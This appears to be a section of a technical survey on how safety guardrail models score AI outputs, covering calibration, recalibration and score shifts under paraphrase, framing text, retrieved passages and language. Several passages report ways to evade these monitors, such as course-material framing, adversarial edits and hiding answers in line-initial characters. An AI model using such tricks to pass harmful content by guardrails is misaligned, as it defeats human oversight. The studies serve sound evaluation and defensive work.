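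In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) found a similar gap between a small text classifier (44.8%) and a reasoning guardrail (10.1%). But the two models had different designs, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Na points out that rescaling the scores can't close this gap because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

Running the guardrail several times and averaging its verdicts would probably not help much. When Na had GuardReasoner-VL-3B redo its reasoning five times, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, so most averages would still be 0 or 1.

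Asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 doesn't solve the problem either. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model. With reasoning turned off and a 1% false-positive rate, stated confidence caught 10.0% of unsafe items on average, compared with 30.6% for token probabilities. On five of the nine datasets, stated confidence caught none. It takes only a few distinct values, which makes it hard to set a strict threshold.

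Averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning looks more promising. In Chegini and colleagues' tests, the average generally matched or beat the better of the two modes. However, they tested it on detecting answers that source documents didn't support, so averaging may not work as well for detecting harmful content. For now, a reasoning guardrail is better suited to labelling outputs than to scoring them. If a method needs finely graded scores, it is safer to use a guardrail that gives its verdict first.

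### Mean score or flag rate

Once every output has a score, the researcher has to summarise the scores, and the choice of summary can change which of two target models looks riskier. Suppose nine of model A's outputs score 0.02 and one scores 0.98, while all ten of model B's outputs score 0.30.

| | Mean score | Flag rate at 0.5 | Flag rate at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.116 | 10% | 10% |
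| Model B | 0.300 | 0% | 100% |

Model A looks safer than model B by mean score, but less safe by flag rate at the usual threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.25, model A looks safer by flag rate too.

Which model is safer depends on what a score of 0.30 means. If 30% of outputs with that score are harmful, model B produces about three harmful outputs in ten and model A about one, so the mean score ranks the models correctly. But the guardrail may also give 0.30 to harmless text on a sensitive subject. Model B may then have produced nothing harmful, in which case the flag rate at 0.5 ranks them correctly.

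The mean is also sensitive to small changes in the scores of safe outputs. If a new template raised the scores of 950 safe outputs out of 1,000 from 0.02 to 0.05, the mean would rise by almost 0.03 without any new flags. Such changes don't affect the flag rate, but it can jump when many scores lie near the threshold. If nearly all scores are 0 or 1, as with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, the mean and the flag rate are almost equal. Reporting both, along with a histogram of the scores, is best.

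### Settings to fix and report

Two researchers can get different results from the same guardrail on the same outputs, so a published score should come with these settings:

| Setting | What to report |
|---|---|
| Template | Its source, whether it asks about the prompt or the response, and any text added before the verdict |
| Policy text | The full wording, and the rule for combining several policies or labels |
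| Model version | The exact name, size and release |
| Numerical precision | The number format of the model and of the final calculation |
| Truncation | The maximum length, and which part of a longer text is missing |
| Threshold | Its value, and how the researcher chose it |

The policy and threshold can matter more than the choice of guardrail. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Google reported an F1 of 0.821 for the 9-billion-parameter *ShieldGemma*, using OpenAI's definitions of harm and the threshold that gave the best result. Padhi and colleagues reported 0.234 for the same model and dataset, using only the "Dangerous Content" policy and a threshold of 0.5.

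On ToxicChat, the threshold seems to explain much of the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma's low F1. Padhi and colleagues found that the model ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 88% of the time, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.177. So most harmful prompts ranked fairly high but still scored below 0.5.

Numerical precision usually has a smaller effect. Meta compared Llama Guard 3 with a compressed version that stores its weights in 8 bits. On English responses, F1 fell from 0.939 to 0.936 and the false-positive rate stayed at 4.0%. Recall on responses in other languages fell from 80.5% to 78.5%.

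Individual scores can still shift. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. If both logits are in that range, changing one by a single step can move a score from 0.50 to 0.53. The format also has no values between 0.996 and 1, so very high scores become identical if the program computes probabilities in bfloat16. Doing the final calculation in 32 bits and saving the logits avoids these extra ties.

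Truncating a guardrail's input may do little harm on public test sets but still matter when the target model writes long answers. Na's small text classifier matched a reasoning guardrail while reading at most 512 tokens, which Na attributes to public test items being short or containing the decisive content early on. A guardrail with that limit could miss instructions for making a weapon at the end of a 2,000-token answer.

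ShieldGemma's template puts the yes-or-no question after the response, so a program that cuts the end of an overlong input removes the question. Even without the question, the formula still returns a number between 0 and 1. The researcher should therefore shorten the response before putting it into the template, and record how many responses were too long.

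## Checking whether the score is a true probability

A risk score of 0.8 is a true probability only if about 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 are unsafe. This match between scores and observed frequencies is called calibration. The formula in the previous section doesn't guarantee calibration, because it turns any two logits into numbers that add up to 1. To check calibration, a researcher has to compare the scores with reference labels.

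The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It uses the guardrail's confidence in its own label, which is the risk score if the label is "unsafe" and 1 minus the risk score if the label is "safe". The researcher sorts the outputs into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, the share of labels that are correct:

ECE = sum over all groups of (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − average confidence|,

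where n is the number of outputs in the group and N is the total number. Here is an example with 200 outputs.

| Confidence | Outputs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.023 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 150 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.105 |

The last column adds up to 0.133, so the ECE is 13.3%. Most of it comes from the 150 outputs on which the guardrail has 98% confidence but a 16% error rate, which makes the guardrail overconfident.

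An ECE of zero doesn't guarantee a correct mean risk score. Suppose 50 outputs score 0.9 and all of them are unsafe, while another 50 score 0.1 and ten of those are unsafe. The guardrail's confidence in its label is 0.9 for every output, and 90 of its 100 labels are correct, so the ECE is zero. But the mean score is 0.50, while 60% of the outputs are unsafe. Computing the ECE by grouping outputs by risk score and comparing each group's mean score with its unsafe share avoids this problem, because the error in the mean can't be larger than that ECE.

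### Why a filter can tolerate poor calibration

A filter needs only a good ranking, because its operator can adjust the threshold to suit the scores. A mean risk score has no threshold, so errors in the individual scores directly affect the mean.

A flag rate is based on a count of the items that score above a threshold. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), a paper on estimating how common something is from classifier scores, points out that such a count treats those items as certainly positive and all others as certainly negative. The count is therefore correct only if the number of false alarms happens to equal the number of misses.

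### Nine guardrails on twelve datasets

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) first raised this question for guardrails in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested three versions of Llama Guard, two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis, WildGuard, MD-Judge and two classifiers from HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks on language models. Seven of their twelve datasets contained prompts, four contained responses, and one contained jailbreak attacks and the responses to them. They left out ShieldGemma because it checks only one policy at a time.

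All nine guardrails had an average ECE above 10%, which Liu and colleagues call poor calibration. For responses, the averages ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for HarmBench's Llama-based classifier, with WildGuard at 18.8% and Llama Guard 3 at 24.0%. For prompts, they ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard.

The main cause was overconfidence. On prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset made for WildGuard, most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence between 90% and 100%. When a guardrail is nearly always certain, its ECE is close to its error rate, so the ECE changes with the mix of safe and unsafe outputs. The table shows this for Llama Guard 3 on the four response datasets, with flag rates calculated from the false-positive and false-negative rates that Liu and colleagues report.

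| Responses from | Truly unsafe | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 55% | 32% | 32.3% |
| SafeRLHF | 50% | 41% | 25.3% |
| HarmBench | 45% | 63% | 27.2% |
| WildGuardMix | 17% | 14% | 11.1% |

Llama Guard 3 has similar ECEs on BeaverTails and HarmBench, but the errors go in opposite directions. Since most of its scores are close to 0 or 1, its mean score would be far too low on BeaverTails and far too high on HarmBench. Because ECE has no sign, it doesn't show this difference, and a researcher should also report the mean score minus the true unsafe share.

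Calibration also depended on which target model wrote the responses. Liu and colleagues split the jailbreak dataset by target model and kept the ten models with enough responses. Llama Guard 3's ECE ranged from 17.1% for responses from Qwen to 36.5% for those from Koala, and WildGuard's ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% for the same two models. If these differences are real, two target models that produce equal amounts of harm could get different mean scores.

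However, each of the ten subsets had only 33 to 69 responses, which Liu and colleagues sorted into 15 confidence groups. With so few responses per group, even a perfectly calibrated guardrail would show large gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. Llama Guard 3's ECE was 20.8% on the whole dataset but averaged 27.8% over the ten subsets, and some of that increase is probably noise. The study is therefore good evidence that calibration varies between target models, but weak evidence of the size of that variation.

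A guardrail can look better calibrated than it is when the target model refuses most attacks. All nine guardrails had an ECE of 0.0% on GPT-4's responses to the same attacks. Liu and colleagues explain that the attacks mostly failed on GPT-4, which gave clear refusals that are easy to classify. A low ECE on refusals is weak evidence of how well calibrated the guardrail would be on the same model's harmful responses.

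On the jailbreak dataset, guardrails were less well calibrated on prompts than on responses. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 34.9% to 69.3% for prompts and from 12.1% to 30.8% for responses. WildGuard had the lowest ECE on prompts, but it was still 34.9%, even though WildGuard classified those prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8%.

### When the prompt raises the response's score

A response's risk score should measure how harmful the response is. To test this, Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every response with a single space. A blank response contains nothing harmful, so it should get a low score after any prompt. The table gives the average risk scores.

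| Guardrail | Blank response to a safe prompt | Blank response to an unsafe prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.37 | 0.84 |

When the prompt was blank as well, Llama Guard 3 scored the pair at only 0.01. The high scores therefore come from the prompts. Liu and colleagues conclude that the guardrails partly classify the prompt even when the task is to classify the response. This may help explain the false alarms on HarmBench, where every prompt is a harmful request.

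A blank response is unusual input, so the guardrails might perform better on real text. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) ran a more realistic version of the test, which attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, for 250 pairs, and measured how much the unsafe prompt raised the result.

| Guardrail | Rise in mean risk score | Rise in flag rate (percentage points) |
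|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.386 | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 0.292 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.206 | 20.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.138 | 13.2 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.122 | 14.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.019 | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.008 | 0.0 |

Some rise may be justified, because "Yes, that should work" is harmless after a question about baking and harmful after a question about poison. But most guardrails moved much more than ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which have separate templates for prompts and responses. Lek and colleagues attribute the difference to these templates. ShieldGemma's result may also partly reflect how rarely it flags anything.

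The prompt's effect on the score matters most in tests made up entirely of attacks. A target model that refuses every request could still get a mean score well above zero, and that score would rise if the researcher chose more alarming prompts. Comparing two target models on the same prompts is more reliable, since the prompts should raise both scores, though not necessarily by the same amount. A researcher can estimate the effect without labels by pairing every prompt in the test set with the same fixed refusal and averaging the scores.

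### Three ways to recalibrate

Liu and colleagues also tried three methods that correct a guardrail's scores without retraining it.

Temperature scaling divides both logits by a number T before converting them into probabilities. The researcher chooses the T that best fits the scores to a set of labelled examples. With the logits from the previous section, 2.0 for "safe" and 0.5 for "unsafe", the risk score is 0.18. With T = 2, the logits become 1.0 and 0.25, and the risk score rises to 0.32. The guardrail still labels the output "safe", because dividing both logits by the same positive number can't change which is larger.

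Temperature scaling can change the mean risk score a lot without changing any label. Suppose 900 outputs have these logits and another 100 have them swapped. The flag rate is 10% before and after scaling, but the mean risk score rises from 0.25 to 0.36. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, so it raises the mean when most outputs have low scores. If 10% of these outputs are truly unsafe, scaling with T = 2 moves the mean further from the true rate.

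Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The researcher gives the guardrail an input without content, such as a space, and treats the resulting probabilities as its built-in bias. They then divide the guardrail's probabilities for each real input by these values and rescale the results to add up to 1. This can change a response's label from "safe" to "unsafe". For example, Llama Guard 3 gave a blank exchange a 98.8% probability of "safe" and 1.2% of "unsafe", so a risk score of 0.18 would become 0.95.

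Batch calibration estimates a guardrail's bias from its average prediction over a batch of unlabelled outputs. It works poorly if the batch really is mostly safe or mostly unsafe, because it treats that imbalance as bias. If the average risk score in a batch is 0.05, the method turns a score of 0.05 into 0.50. On SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only unsafe prompts, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%. It is poorly suited to measuring how often a target model produces harm, because it removes the difference the researcher wants to measure.

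The table gives the average ECE on the four response datasets, in percent.

| Guardrail | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis Defensive | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Aegis Permissive | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
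| HarmBench (Llama) | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |
| WildGuard | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |

Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine guardrails, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 points. It made MD-Judge worse, probably because MD-Judge wasn't overconfident to begin with. Contextual calibration worked better on prompts, where it lowered the average ECE of every guardrail except WildGuard. On responses, it made seven of the nine worse.

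These gains may understate what temperature scaling can do, because Liu and colleagues chose each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and then applied it to everything else. The XSTest temperature raised Llama Guard 3's ECE on WildGuardMix responses from 11.1% to 13.0%, while a temperature chosen on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data lowered it to 8.6%. Hu also fitted temperatures on data from the same benchmarks as the test items, and cut the ECE of general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. A hundred labelled responses from the model under test are therefore likely to be more useful for fitting the temperature than a larger public dataset.

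Calibration also depends on how common harm is in the labelled examples. Suppose a guardrail is perfectly calibrated on a dataset where half the outputs are unsafe, so that 90% of outputs scored 0.9 are unsafe. A researcher then uses it on a target model with only 5% unsafe outputs, which otherwise resemble those in the dataset. There are now 19 safe outputs for every unsafe one, so the odds that an output scored 0.9 is unsafe fall from 9:1 to 9:19. Only 32% of outputs with that score are now unsafe, even though the guardrail hasn't changed.

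Temperature scaling can't fix this because it can only move all scores towards 0.5 or all away from it. Platt scaling, another common method, also adds a constant that can shift all scores towards "safe" or all towards "unsafe", so that the mean score matches the true rate on the labelled data.

Scores can have the correct mean overall and still give wrong comparisons between groups. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) applied Platt scaling to a classifier that detects values in news articles and political manifestos. The paper explains that if manifestos express a value more often for reasons the classifier doesn't capture, the estimated average for manifestos stays too low and the one for news stays too high. Similarly, if one of two target models produces more harm of a kind that the guardrail can't detect, a correction fitted to both models together would make them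 look more alike than they are. A researcher who wants to compare them needs labelled outputs from each.

Fine-tuning a guardrail for another purpose can also improve its calibration. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained guardrails to give the same score to different wordings of a response, and ECE fell by up to 40%.

### A guardrail that predicts the text from the label

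LLaDA-Guard, the guardrail that Lek and colleagues introduced, gets its score by assuming a label and testing how well it can predict the response, whereas other guardrails read the response and predict the label. It builds on a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words anywhere in a text.

To score a response, LLaDA-Guard hides about 15% of it and calculates how likely the hidden words are if the label is "unsafe", then repeats this for "safe". By default, it averages over three random choices of hidden words for each label. The difference between the two log-likelihoods, s, gives the risk score:

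risk score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s)).

The risk score is 0.5 when the hidden words are equally likely under both labels (s = 0), and 0.82 when s is 1.5 in favour of "unsafe". The formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, and Lek and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of each. For a target model that rarely produces unsafe text, the scores would need the kind of correction described above.

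Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 other guardrails on seven datasets. The last column of the table shows their average results on the three datasets that contain responses.

| Guardrail | ECE on all seven datasets | ECE on the three response datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 12.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 6.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 6.5% |
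| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 8.9% |

LLaDA-Guard has the lowest ECE overall, but its advantage comes from the prompt datasets. On responses, WildGuard and Granite Guardian do equally well or slightly better. However, unsafe prompts affected LLaDA-Guard less than they affected most other guardrails. In the test with matched responses, an unsafe prompt raised its mean score by 0.099 and its flag rate by 6 points.

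Llama Guard 4 has an unremarkable ECE, but it makes some errors with extreme confidence. Its negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident errors heavily, was 1.69, while no other guardrail exceeded 0.65.

Lek and colleagues took their reference labels from the datasets, counting a text as unsafe if its dataset label was harmful, toxic, against policy or deserving of refusal. The "true probability" in their ECE therefore means something slightly different in each dataset.

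### The same guardrail with two different ECEs

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) also measured the calibration of the smallest Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) in *UNIGUARD*. They found an ECE of 2.1% on BeaverTails, while Lek and colleagues found 10.5%, though their F1 scores were almost the same (86.0% and 86.4%). On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the ECEs were 4.5% and 28.8%, respectively.

Part of the reason may be that Lek and colleagues counted the "Controversial" label as unsafe. The two teams may also have used different samples or read the probabilities differently. Whatever the cause, a published ECE depends on the guardrail, the scoring rule and the dataset, so a researcher can't rely on it after changing any of these.

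Pham and colleagues mainly studied formats that are rare in guardrail training data, such as logs of AI agents using tools. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, responses, conversations and agent logs, then fine-tuned the small Qwen3Guard on them to create a new guardrail, UniGuard. Part of the training compares UniGuard's confidence on one version of a case with the average probability it gives to the correct label on other versions, and penalises overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence.

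| Test set | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | UniGuard with temperature scaling | UniGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 49.2% | 22.4% | 7.9% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 41.4% | 20.7% | 10.0% |
| DynaBench | 39.5% | 12.3% | 5.9% |

The middle column shows the ECE when temperature scaling replaces UniGuard's own calibration training. The improvement is large but mostly limited to unfamiliar formats. On eight ordinary tests of prompts and responses, UniGuard's ECE was almost the same as Qwen3Guard's, and on BeaverTails it rose from 2.1% to 3.1%. UniGuard is therefore more useful for scoring agents than chat responses.

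The labels in the three test sets come from different sources. *ATBench* (2026) consists of synthetic agent logs that people checked in full. DynaBench's 543 test conversations follow handwritten descriptions of how an assistant breaks or keeps a rule (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, *DynaGuard*, 2025). PolicyGuardBench has automatic labels, and 89.8% of the new labels matched the originals when a sample was labelled again (*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, 2025).

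That agreement rate limits how precisely anyone can measure calibration on PolicyGuardBench. If 10% of the benchmark's labels were wrong, a guardrail that was always right and always certain would have an ECE of 10%, about the same as UniGuard's. An ECE well below the label error rate wouldn't show that a guardrail is well calibrated to actual harm.

### Risk as a forecast

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead defines risk as the probability that a finished response will be unsafe, which its guardrail estimates from the first few tokens. This probability has a concrete meaning because the same opening can lead to different endings when a language model samples its words at random.

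To create training data, Huang and colleagues stopped a target model after 5 to 15 tokens and had it finish the response 16 times. A judge model labelled each version as safe or unsafe, and they used the share of unsafe versions as the correct risk. If 4 of the 16 were unsafe, the risk was 0.25. They then trained ProbGuard to predict this number from the prompt and the target model's probabilities for its 50 most likely tokens at each step.

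This score and an ordinary risk score can differ for the same response. If the first ten tokens of a response lead to harm 40% of the time, a perfect forecast at that point is 0.40. If the response then ends harmlessly, a good guardrail should score the finished text near 0. The forecast is better for measuring how a target model tends to behave on a prompt, and the ordinary score for judging the text a user received.

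Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on three target models and three prompt sets, and it had the lowest ECE in eight of the nine combinations. For Qwen3-8B on prompts from the PKU dataset, its ECE after ten tokens was 2.5%, compared with 15.4% for ShieldGemma and 42.0% for Llama Guard 3. Because ECE compares predicted risk with actual risk, it is also an upper bound on the error in the mean predicted risk. But these results are weak evidence of how well the other guardrails score finished responses, because Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma weren't built to predict the rest of a response from ten tokens.

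Sixteen versions also give only a rough estimate of the risk. When Huang and colleagues compared these estimates with ones from 128 versions, the typical difference was 0.07, and 3.6% of cases switched between safe and unsafe.

The labels behind these risks came from CalibEval, a judge model that the same team trained, so ProbGuard's score is the probability that CalibEval would label the finished response unsafe. On 1,000 labeled responses from the PKU dataset, CalibEval matched 94.3% of the dataset's labels and flagged 5.8% of the responses marked safe. GPT-5 matched 79.1% of the labels and flagged 41.4% of the responses marked safe. If GPT-5 had been the judge, ProbGuard would probably have learned to give much higher scores to the same openings.

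## Checking whether the score changes when the harm does not

A guardrail can be well calibrated on average and still change its score when someone rewords a response. To test for this, a researcher changes the form of a response, asks people to confirm that it is as harmful as before, and runs the guardrail on both versions. Because the harm is the same, a consistent change in the score is an error by the guardrail.

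This error matters most when comparing target models, because their writing styles differ. One may open with a disclaimer and answer in bullet points, while another writes long paragraphs. If the guardrail misses more harm in long paragraphs, the second model will look safer than it is.

### The same responses in three styles

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on four guardrails. It used 100 responses from JailbreakBench, half of which a majority of three human annotators had labelled harmful. A language model, told to keep the information the same, rewrote each response as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels. Their agreement with those labels was 1.00 for lists, 0.99 for news reports and 1.00 for stories.

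| Guardrail | False-negative rate: original | List | News | Story | False-positive rate: original | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (Llama 2) | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard 7B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The story style raised the false-negative rate by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench classifier and 20 points for ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 3's rate barely changed, though it flagged three more of the 50 harmless responses. The list style made little difference to any of the three classifiers.

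Suppose two target models each produce 10% unsafe outputs, but the first writes in the original style and the second writes its outputs as stories. With these error rates, ShieldGemma would flag 14.0% of the first model's outputs and 6.6% of the second's, so a reader would conclude that the second model was twice as safe.

The test set is small, so each harmful response counts for two points. WildGuard's rise comes from only five more misses. Even if no other verdict changed, chance would produce five changes in the same direction about one time in sixteen. The HarmBench classifier's twelve more misses are too many to explain by chance.

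Eiras and colleagues also altered responses to mislead the guardrails. The changes raised every guardrail's false-negative rate and made WildGuard miss all 50 harmful responses.

### When a paraphrase changes the score

A risk score can change a lot even when the subject and length of the text do not. Pinneri and Louizos report that a guardrail gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a risk score of 0.02 and the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.59. Target models often repeat a stock refusal, so a model that usually used the second wording could get a high mean risk score even if it refused every request.

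They then had a small language model paraphrase a large set of responses. At least one paraphrase changed Llama Guard 3 8B's label for 50% of the responses it had confidently labelled unsafe and 0.25% of those it had confidently labelled safe. For Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, the figures were 60% and 0.06%.

These percentages overstate how unstable a single verdict is. If each paraphrase had a 5% chance of changing the label, independently of the others, a set of ten would contain at least one change 40% of the time. The same small model also checked whether the paraphrases kept their meaning, and some clearly didn't. In one pair, a sentence about people being required to return to their "national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country." The second sentence is more hostile, so a higher risk score may be correct.

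Pinneri and Louizos report that temperature scaling cut the rate of label changes among ShieldGemma's ambiguous responses from 50% to 3%. But temperature scaling never changes the label a response gets, so the rate probably fell only because many stable responses moved into the ambiguous group. Their fine-tuning did change labels, and it cut the average rate of label changes for Llama Guard 3 8B from 45% to 25%.

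### Separating flips from a judge's own noise

Adding text around a response avoids faulty paraphrases, because the response itself stays the same. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, used this design on 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench. They placed one of nine fixed passages before or after each response. The passages included a disclaimer, a moral reflection and a claim that the text was course material. They compared the verdicts of eight automatic judges, including two guardrails, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard.

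Their flip rate is the share of a judge's correct verdicts on the original replies that changed once the passage was added. But some judges change their verdict when they score the same text again. Zhou and colleagues therefore had most judges score the original replies three times, and called the share with inconsistent verdicts the noise floor. A flip rate is evidence of a style effect only if it is clearly above that floor. For Llama Guard 4, they could repeat the scoring only on the altered replies. The table shows the results for harmful replies with three of the passages.

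| Judge | Noise floor | Course material | Token refusal | Moral reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.3% | 12.3% | 8.3% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 0.5% | 1.0% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.0% |

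DeepSeek-Chat's 3.5% flip rate is below its noise floor, the rate at which its verdicts changed when the same input was repeated, so it is not evidence of a style effect. Llama Guard 4's flips were almost all systematic. With the course-material passage, 11.9% of replies flipped on all three repeats, so a majority vote over several runs would hardly help.

Some passages made Llama Guard 4 stricter. When a moralising warning was added at the end, it flagged 16 harmful replies it had missed before and still flagged all those it had caught. The published counts imply that it flagged 277 of the 300 harmful replies in their original form, 244 with the course-material passage and 293 with the warning. An attack success rate based on these flags would be 92%, 81% or 98% for the same harmful content.

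Flips were concentrated in certain categories. With the course-material passage, Llama Guard 4 flipped on 35% of the privacy replies and 33% of the disinformation replies, but on only 3% of the fraud replies and none of the 15 malware replies. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends in with prose more easily than with code. Llama Guard 4's flip rates were similar across the four target models, at 10% to 15%, while GPT-4o-mini's varied much more. With the token refusal, GPT-4o-mini flipped on 39% of Vicuna's replies and 8% of GPT-4's, so its verdicts could distort a comparison between those two models even if both used the same opening.

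Two annotators checked 145 items, including 100 flips. They confirmed that 90 of the flips were errors by the judge. The other ten were errors in the benchmark, which had labelled the replies as refusals even though they contained usable harmful content. One annotator was an author, and the other checked only 40 items.

The largest effects come from passages that resemble deliberate evasion, and few target models would write these unprompted. The passages that only changed the tone are closer to ordinary differences between models. On average, they flipped 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts, an effect that would matter only when two target models have similar flag rates.

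### Documents in the guardrail's input

Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's question before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A guardrail that reads the conversation may then receive several pages of unrelated text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by adding five Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful questions. The study tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general gpt-oss models given the same classification instructions.

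When the guardrails judged the questions, the encyclopedia passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, from 3% to 24% depending on the guardrail. About 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the average false-negative rate rose by about seven points. On 1,569 harmless questions, about 14% of verdicts changed, but most of those changes were corrections. These results suggest that encyclopedia text makes guardrails more likely to return "safe", so they miss more harmful questions and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones.

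For responses, the guardrails judged the same text with and without the passages in the user's question. On average, 8.4% of verdicts flipped. These responses had no reference labels, so She and colleagues checked 30 flips per guardrail by hand. Overall, 64% went from right to wrong, but this varied from 80% for Llama Guard 4 to 33% for Llama Guard 3. Most of the checked flips for Llama Guard 3 were therefore corrections, so counting every flip as an error would have misjudged it. Thirty flips per guardrail are too few to estimate these shares precisely.

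The flips on responses had no strong direction. The team inspected 200 of them, including 50 from harmless questions, and found that 46.5% went from safe to unsafe. If that split held for all the flips, the flag rate would fall by only about 0.6 points, even though one verdict in twelve had changed. The changes might not show up in an evaluation that reports only an average, but they would affect a method that acts on individual scores.

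A single passage caused nearly as many flips as ten. Telling the guardrail to ignore the passages modestly reduced flips on responses for all five models. The number of flips also depended on which model wrote the response. Gemma 7B's responses had the fewest flips with Llama Guard 4 and the most with gpt-oss-20B. A researcher who compares an assistant with and without search should give the guardrail only the user's original question in both cases.

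### Language and the form of the request

Translating a response changes its words but should not change how harmful it is. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated 356 English responses into five languages and had six general-purpose models judge every version. On advice in fields such as finance, Cohere's Command A gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time, but a judge that called 99% of responses safe at random would agree with itself 98% of the time. Command A's Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does, was only 0.09. On violent and criminal requests, four of the six judges had an alpha between 0.75 and 0.80.

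In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails in Chinese. They wrote 538 risky queries, disguised them in 21 ways and collected answers from four target models. On 35,508 answers to the disguised queries, Llama Guard 4 caught 43% of unsafe answers and flagged 8% of safe ones. WildGuard caught 23% and flagged 3%. PolyGuard, a multilingual guardrail, caught 43% of unsafe answers but also flagged 69% of safe ones.

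One disguised format hides the answer in the first characters of separate lines. It produced unsafe answers 91% of the time, the highest rate of any format, yet none of the seven guardrails caught more than 26.4% of them. Judging by flag rate would therefore make this format look like one of the safest.

This is weaker evidence than a test with matched pairs, because the disguise changes the answer as well as the query. The benchmark also has no English version, so it can't show how much of the error comes from the language. Its reference labels come mostly from other language models, with experts checking samples, and some depend on a strict policy. For example, the benchmark labels one answer unsafe because it accurately translates a French sentence that praises smoking, but a guardrail with a narrower policy could reasonably label it safe.

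### The judge's instructions

Rewording a judge's instructions can also change the score when the harm stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of one set of instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and used them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. It varied by 20.1 percentage points even among three versions that had the same structure and described the judge as a safety expert in different words.

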